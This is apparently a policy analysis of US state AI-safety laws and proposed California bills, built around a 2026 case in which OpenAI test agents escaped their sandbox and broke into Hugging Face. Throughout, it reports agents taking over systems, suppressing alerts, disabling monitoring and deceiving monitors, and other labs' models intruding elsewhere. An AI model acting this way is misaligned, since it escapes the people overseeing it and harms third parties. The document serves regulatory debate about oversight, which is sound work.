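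Two of SB 1047's four kinds of safety incident match the facts, and neither required deception or injury. One was a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. But the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model's criminal conduct. The hack arguably did increase that risk, because agents with administrator access to another company's servers are more dangerous than agents in a sandbox, at least until someone stops them. The opposing argument is that the hack only revealed an existing danger, since the models were just as capable the day before.

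The RAISE bill of June 2025 avoided that argument. It listed nearly the same four kinds of event but required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so an incident that revealed a danger was enough. Its monetary threshold for critical harm was higher, at $1 billion, but the amount matters less when the test is whether an event is evidence of future risk.

| Definition | What would have made the incident reportable | Likely result |
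|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE as amended | Deception of OpenAI that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |
| SB 53, text of July 8, 2025 | Loss of control that damages property, or deception of OpenAI | Reportable |
| SB 1047 | Unrequested action by a model, or a critical failure of controls, that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | More likely than not |
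| RAISE, June 2025 | The same kinds of event, if they give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk | Probably reportable |

New York's amended law was not yet in force in July. Illinois's SB 315, also enacted, uses the same definition as the California and New York laws, according to Arnold and Llerena, so Illinois would have had the same problem.

### Whether SB 1047 would have made a difference

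Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Whether he is right depends on which part of the bill he means.

On reporting, he probably is. OpenAI would have had 72 hours from July 20 to report to the Attorney General, and by July 23 it had already made the incident public. A report about the events of early July would have been more valuable. If the takeover that responders found on July 5 counted as a critical failure of controls, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But that takeover had harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and the company could have argued that it did not demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe.

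SB 1047's audits would have been useful mostly after the event. OpenAI voluntarily invited in the METR and Redwood researchers and gave them extensive access, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But it limited them to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". An auditor under the bill would have had to check whether the company had followed its own safety protocol, though perhaps not until after July.

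Wiener's case is weakest on prevention. SB 1047 barred companies from using an unreasonably risky model but exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop the test and did so once it understood what was happening. On June 27 it could have stopped but chose to continue.

The bill might have helped with that decision, because it required each protocol to set out the conditions for shutting a model down. A rule that staff must stop any test in which agents attack the company's own network could have ended this test two weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI would have had to write such a rule and follow it, and it could have put the same promise in its framework under SB 53.

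### Proof before information

Legislatures require incident reports because companies know much more about their models than the state does. Under SB 53's deception category, a company has to report an event only once it has concluded that the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. As Arnold and Llerena point out, often nobody can tell whether it does until they have investigated.

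In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues needed about $400,000 worth of AI computing to analyze the transcripts and learn whether the agents had been deceptive. Most of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The researchers relied heavily on AI models for the analysis and warn that the models made mistakes. A state office could not have done this from outside, and a company that does not investigate may never discover that it has something to report.

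A report under SB 53 would have told OES little anyway, because the law requires little more than a short description of what happened. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether similar incidents had happened before, and what the company would change before testing again. OpenAI has since answered several of these questions publicly, in far more detail than the law would have required.

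OES may still learn something about the hack from the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires. OpenAI said in July that its safety advisory group would review the incident after the investigation was complete. If the group assesses catastrophic risk in that review, OpenAI should send OES a summary, even if the hack was not a critical safety incident.

Arnold and Llerena propose basing reports on facts a company can observe early. A company would report an event that is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a field such as hacking or biology, or reveals a failure of safety or security. They would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They also want regulators to have the power to adjust the list and ask follow-up questions.

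### The case for a narrow rule

Models misbehave constantly in small ways. In one training task, an OpenAI agent took full control of its own computer just to change the time shown on a social media post. It had acted outside its instructions and defeated a control, but reporting it would have wasted time. OpenAI has reviewed millions of agent runs for misconduct since the incident. If one in a thousand led to a report, OES would receive thousands of reports and could easily miss the important ones.

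Harm is also a clear test of whether an incident must be reported. Engineers know whether someone has been injured, but they may disagree about whether a model was deceptive or merely persistent. Companies that face penalties for failing to report need to know what the law requires.

A broad reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic's representative told the August hearing that the company had searched 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Nobody had required the search, and a company that expected to have to file an embarrassing report might not have done it. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues worried that a critical report could make developers less willing to invite outside investigators. Arnold and Llerena accept that bad rules can have this effect.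 They suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reports by doing fewer assessments, and letting companies combine and anonymize some reports.

Defenders of the current rule can also point out that the public found out anyway. OpenAI published its account a day after making the connection, and a spokesperson said it had been in touch with law enforcement. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so this case does not show what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had noticed. Companies' disclosure since then has been mixed. Google did not confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into a government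 health portal in June.

The risk of too many reports is a good reason to avoid a rule as broad as "any unrequested action", but it does not justify waiting for an injury. A legislature could require a short, confidential notice whenever a developer's model enters another organization's systems without permission, and a fuller report only if officials ask for one. Staff could apply that test without judging the model's intent or the likelihood of a catastrophe. The rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and all three of Anthropic's cases. SB 53's deception category would probably miss the Anthropic cases, in which the models got out because of a configuration mistake and acted on the mistaken assumption that they were still in an exercise.

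Such a notice would still have come too late for Hugging Face. The state would have needed a report about the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems in June and early July to learn of the danger before the break-in. That would require a company to report a failure that had so far affected only itself.

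## Lawsuit and stricter proposals, August to December 2026

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which are both much older than SB 53 and apply to any business. By then OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Illinois had enacted a similar law with the annual audits that California and New York had dropped. On December 7, California legislators introduced two stricter bills, which are still only proposals. AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers, and SB 27 would limit how fast developers could advance.

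### What California alleges

Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than two months later. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran the tests in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

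OpenAI has published much of this itself, including the warnings its staff received in June and early July and its decision to switch off the filters. The two sides will probably argue more about whether what happened was illegal than about what happened. They differ on one point, which is how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned this from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's published account, it found out from an alert in its own systems.

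Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception. He alleges that it assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The complaint describes the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern that includes attacks on a foreign government's health database and on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the episodes were, and Bonta accuses the company of withholding the details. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

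OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

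Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Google models have also broken into other organizations' systems. This could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does not excuse misleading statements.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead people, but not that any customer relied on them and lost money.

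The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a court found 10,000 violations by OpenAI, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, or 25 times what SB 53 allows for a single violation.

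A public nuisance is something, such as a polluted stream, that endangers health or interferes with the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state can ask a court to make whoever is responsible end the nuisance or pay to clean it up. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. They later settled for $305 million. That precedent helps explain why Bonta stresses how much OpenAI knew.

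Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. The California Attorney General's Office argues in its announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove than the deception claim. Lead paint was still on people's walls when that case went to court, but the attack on Hugging Face ended within days. OpenAI can argue that nothing remains to abate, and that the chance of another escape is not yet a harm to a considerable number of people. Bonta answers that the danger continues. According to Boone, he cites OpenAI's disclosure, months after the attack, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

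### What the choice of laws shows about SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53, because a violation of almost any other law can show that a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta did not need SB 53 to bring the case, and the older laws offer him more.

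| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state has to show | A broken framework, a missing document or incident report, or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | A serious and unreasonable danger or interference affecting many people |
| Does it cover unsafe testing? | Only if the company's framework promised something safer | Possibly, as an unfair practice | Yes, if the testing endangers the public |
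| Main remedies | Up to $1 million per violation | Court orders and up to $2,500 per violation | An order to end the danger |

The remedies are probably the simplest explanation. Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53 gives him no express power to ask for that. The law's fines are also small for a company of OpenAI's size.

A claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would have contradicted OES, which had already told legislators that no report was due. Bonta's own allegations make OES's position harder to defend, because he writes that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

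The 80 losses of control are more troubling for SB 53, because the law would have required reports on few or none of them if nobody was hurt. The state learned the number only by opening an investigation after another company disclosed an attack.

The nuisance claim also resembles SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which legislators left out of SB 53. Under both, a judge decides after the fact whether a developer's precautions were good enough. SB 1047 listed factors for the judge to weigh. Nuisance law is older and has no such list for AI, so developers still faced a vaguer duty of care after opponents defeated SB 1047.

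Despite this, SB 53 can still be useful. Prosecutors often choose laws that courts have already interpreted, and no court has interpreted SB 53. The law requires large developers to put their safety commitments in writing, which should make it easier to prove deception when they break them.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, two years after opposing SB 1047 and three months before the suit. Its position was already shifting in June, when OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cited SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of "a meaningful consensus" and as a practical starting point for federal law. The Illinois bill requires audits, so OpenAI was endorsing a model stricter than California's.

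When a large company asks for regulation, people often suspect that it wants to burden its competitors. The suspicion has some basis, because the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a new rule costs $2 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it, while one with $500 million spends 0.4 percent.

How far the suspicion holds depends on which developers the law covers. SB 53 already exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its duties, so stricter versions of those duties would fall mainly on OpenAI and companies like it. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the December bills, Mowshowitz (2026) expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture and replies that they would actively disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is a good answer for small startups, but less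 so for a company just above the threshold, which would have to meet the full duties with far less money than those three.

OpenAI also had a simpler motive. It had just gone through an embarrassing disclosure that SB 53, as OES read it, did not require. A stricter reporting rule would make its rivals disclose such incidents too, which would help the public as well as OpenAI.

### Illinois's annual audits

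Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in Chicago on July 6 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI's agents began their escape two days later. The act regulates large AI developers and, like SB 53, requires them to report on their models' risks.

The Illinois law's main addition is a third-party audit. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that an independent body must examine a developer's safety practices each year and that the bill passed with broad support. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls the provision the first mandatory annual audit requirement for large AI models.

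A developer is unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state, so an audit done for Illinois would largely cover what the company does in California and New York. Illinois's audits will also show whether there are enough qualified auditors, which California legislators doubted in 2025.

A company with a vague safety plan could easily pass an audit that checked only whether it followed the plan. To address this, Brookings proposes a federal system in which a neutral technical agency such as NIST would set the standards, approved agencies would do the audits, and every frontier model would need a government license based on the results. Shared standards would make audits more meaningful, but licensing would let the government keep a model off the market, which goes far beyond what Illinois, New York or California has enacted.

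### AB 1: evaluators inside the companies

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on the first day of California's new session. Her committee had added audits to SB 53 that were later removed. Two groups that had worked on SB 53, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are sponsoring the new bill. Mowshowitz adds that Bonta and the state Department of Justice are co-sponsoring it, which they do for only a handful of bills a year, and that the Assembly's Speaker is a co-author.

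Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's case for the bill starts with the Hugging Face attack. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that much of what people know about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosures. It argues that "public accountability cannot rely simply on the companies' willingness to share information."

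The table compares SB 53 with AB 1 as introduced, using the summaries by Bauer-Kahan's office and Mowshowitz.

| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
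| Loss of control | Reportable if someone is killed or injured | Reportable in cases like those of summer 2026 |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if life is in imminent danger |
| Risk assessment | Developer describes its approach | Developer must assess catastrophic risk before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
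| Emergency powers | None | OES can issue emergency orders |
| AI that improves itself | Not a separate kind of catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk |

#### A wider definition

The new compute threshold matches the European Union's and would cover many more models. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) also reports that AB 1 would extend the state's rules to more companies and more of the development process.

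The new spending test changes who counts as large. A startup that spends $400 million a year on frontier research but earns only $50 million has light duties under SB 53 and would have full duties under AB 1. A conglomerate with $2 billion in revenue that spends $60 million on frontier research would go from full duties to light ones. Spending matches the risk better than revenue does, because the danger comes from the models a company builds and not from its sales. But spending is harder for outsiders to check, since a private company may publish neither its revenue nor its research spending and can argue about what counts as frontier research.

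The main objection to a lower compute threshold is that it could cover harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), written before AB 1, warned that an overly broad definition would subject relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. AB 1 reduces this problem by limiting its strongest duties to the developers that spend the most, but a small developer above 10^25 operations would still have to report incidents within a day and assess its models for catastrophic risk.

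#### What an embedded evaluator could do

PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the evaluators as independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies. The idea has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and federal bank examiners work inside the largest banks.

The state assigns the on-site evaluator, so a company cannot choose a lenient one, as it could with an annual auditor. The evaluator can also see problems as they happen. Someone on site might have questioned OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the hacking test continue, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An annual auditor would have read about that decision months later.

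Resident inspectors can come to see things the company's way after years of working beside its staff, so regulators usually rotate them. California would also have to compete with the companies it inspects to recruit people who can understand frontier research. Evaluators would see trade secrets and possibly model weights, which would make them another target for thieves and foreign spies.

#### Faster reports and emergency orders

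Under AB 1's 24-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 21, the day after it connected the attack to its models. It made the incident public that day anyway. The bill would have helped more if it also covered the agents' takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI's responders found on July 5. The state would then have received a report by July 6, five days before the break-in.

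Business groups thought 15 days was too short for SB 53, so they are likely to object strongly to 24 hours. Early reports will often be incomplete or wrong, but this matters less if officials treat them as warnings and let companies correct them later. The number of reports also seems manageable. If OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control are typical of a large developer, OES would receive dozens or perhaps hundreds of reports a year, not the thousands that a much broader rule could produce.

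Reporting an incident does not by itself trigger an investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the attack, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Under AB 1, OES could order a company to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about it. That power is the closest California has come to reviving SB 1047's shutdown requirement, though under AB 1 a state office could give the order itself. A mistaken order could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and the harm would depend largely on how quickly the company could challenge it.

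Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 and thinks it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", but he expects legislators to fix some technical problems first.

### SB 27: limits on the pace of development

State Senator Josh Becker's bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, deals mainly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. The fear is that each generation would arrive before people could finish testing the last one. Becker's office says in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* that the bill aims to ensure that AI safety "keeps pace with innovation".

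The bill combines transparency requirements with limits on computing, as White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports. Mowshowitz lists its main controls:

- a cap on the share of its computing power that a developer can use for AI research and development
- a minimum amount that it must spend on safety and security
- a delay before it can use a new model for AI research
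- possible limits on how fast, or how far, capabilities can advance, which the government could adjust over time

If each model helps build the next and this takes four months, a developer could produce three generations a year. A two-month delay before using each new model for research would lengthen the cycle to six months, so the developer could produce only two. The delay would also give its staff and outside evaluators two months to study each model.

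The cap on computing is more doubtful. If the limit were 20 percent, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for AI research. It could buy another 100,000 chips and double its research within the limit. A rival with 10,000 chips could use only 2,000, however careful it was. A proportional cap therefore preserves the leaders' advantage and rewards companies for buying more hardware. Officials would also have to decide whether an experiment that improves a product counts as AI research. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, likes AB 1 but told followers that he had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of these caps.

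Another objection is that the state might set the limits badly. Mowshowitz shares this worry and writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier. He supports it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But a bill that passes in 2027 normally takes effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house passes it as an urgency measure. A January 2028 start would be too late under Mowshowitz's shortest forecast, while slower progress would leave more time to design better limits.

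SB 27 would also be easier to challenge in court than SB 53. A limit on research would affect a company's products everywhere, and opponents could argue that the burden on interstate commerce is far greater than any benefit to Californians.

### The politics of the December bills

Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the session's first day, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. Mowshowitz writes that SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a Senate package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. AB 1 looks moderate by comparison, which may help it pass.

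The bills have influential supporters. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that in October legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 carry out recommendations from a recent report by Newsom's administration, and go further in places. Newsom will leave office before either bill can reach the governor, but Focal News reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, also backs new rules. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, have praised one or both bills.

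The largest threat to AB 1 and SB 27 is probably federal preemption. The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations might spare SB 53, which is older, but the case for sparing the two newer bills would be much weaker. Their supporters therefore have reason to pass them quickly, and companies that dislike the bills have a new reason to want a federal law.

### What the Carnegie and AEI reports recommend

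Two think tanks reviewed the state laws that autumn, before legislators introduced the December bills. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute in October, compared the California, New York and Illinois laws and concluded that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reached a similar view of SB 53 in a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They wrote that governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Laws that make companies produce evidence are meant to ease this dilemma.

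Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more explicit in the Carnegie report, writing that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up the field of outside evaluation, make sure companies tell the government enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They also treat some basic matters as unsettled, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be.

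Several contributors to the report have since joined organizations with a stake in its answers. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is at OpenAI. The report discloses both moves and says the two did their work on it before changing jobs.

AB 1 addresses all three Carnegie priorities, and its reporting changes fit Bailey's preference for transparency. His warning about prescriptive rules applies more strongly to SB 27, because a fixed cap on computing could be out of date within months. Becker's bill partly addresses this by letting officials change the limits. To do that well, they would need to know what was happening inside the companies, and most of that information would have to come from the reports and evaluators in AB 1.
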